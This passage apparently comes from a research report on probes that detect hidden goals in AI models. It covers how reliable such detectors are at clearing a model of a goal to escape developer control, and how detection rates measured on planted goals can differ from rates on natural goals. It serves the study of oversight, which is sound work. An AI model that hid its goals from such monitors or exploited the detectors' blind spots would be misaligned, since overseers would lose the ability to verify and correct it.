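The objection is much weaker when a developer wants to use the detector to clear a model. Cooney and colleagues give the example of arguing that there is less than a 5 percent chance that a model believes it has a goal of escaping its developer's control. Suppose the initial chance is 10 percent and the hypothetical probe does not flag the model's denial. With a sensitivity of 72 percent, the chance falls to about 3 percent, which is below the 5 percent limit. But if researchers measured that sensitivity on planted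 goals, and the probe catches only 20 percent of natural ones, the same result leaves the chance at about 8 percent.

Using several tools does not remove this problem if they all miss the same models. Security officials also described the polygraph as one of several checks, yet some agencies did not wait for the others once a new employee had passed it. A developer could make the same mistake by shortening other audits because a detector found no hidden goals.

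A false alarm also matters more when someone acts on it. Smith and colleagues argue that developers will need good evidence that a detector works before they take costly steps based on its results, such as pausing a model's deployment. The standard should therefore depend on the decision. A company that uses a probe to choose which replies to read mainly needs to know the probe's error rates and whether it finds things other checks miss. Before the company pauses a deployment because of an alarm, it should also know how often the detector flags models that have no hidden goals. Declaring a model free of hidden goals would require a detector that meets all seven standards, and no published detector yet does.
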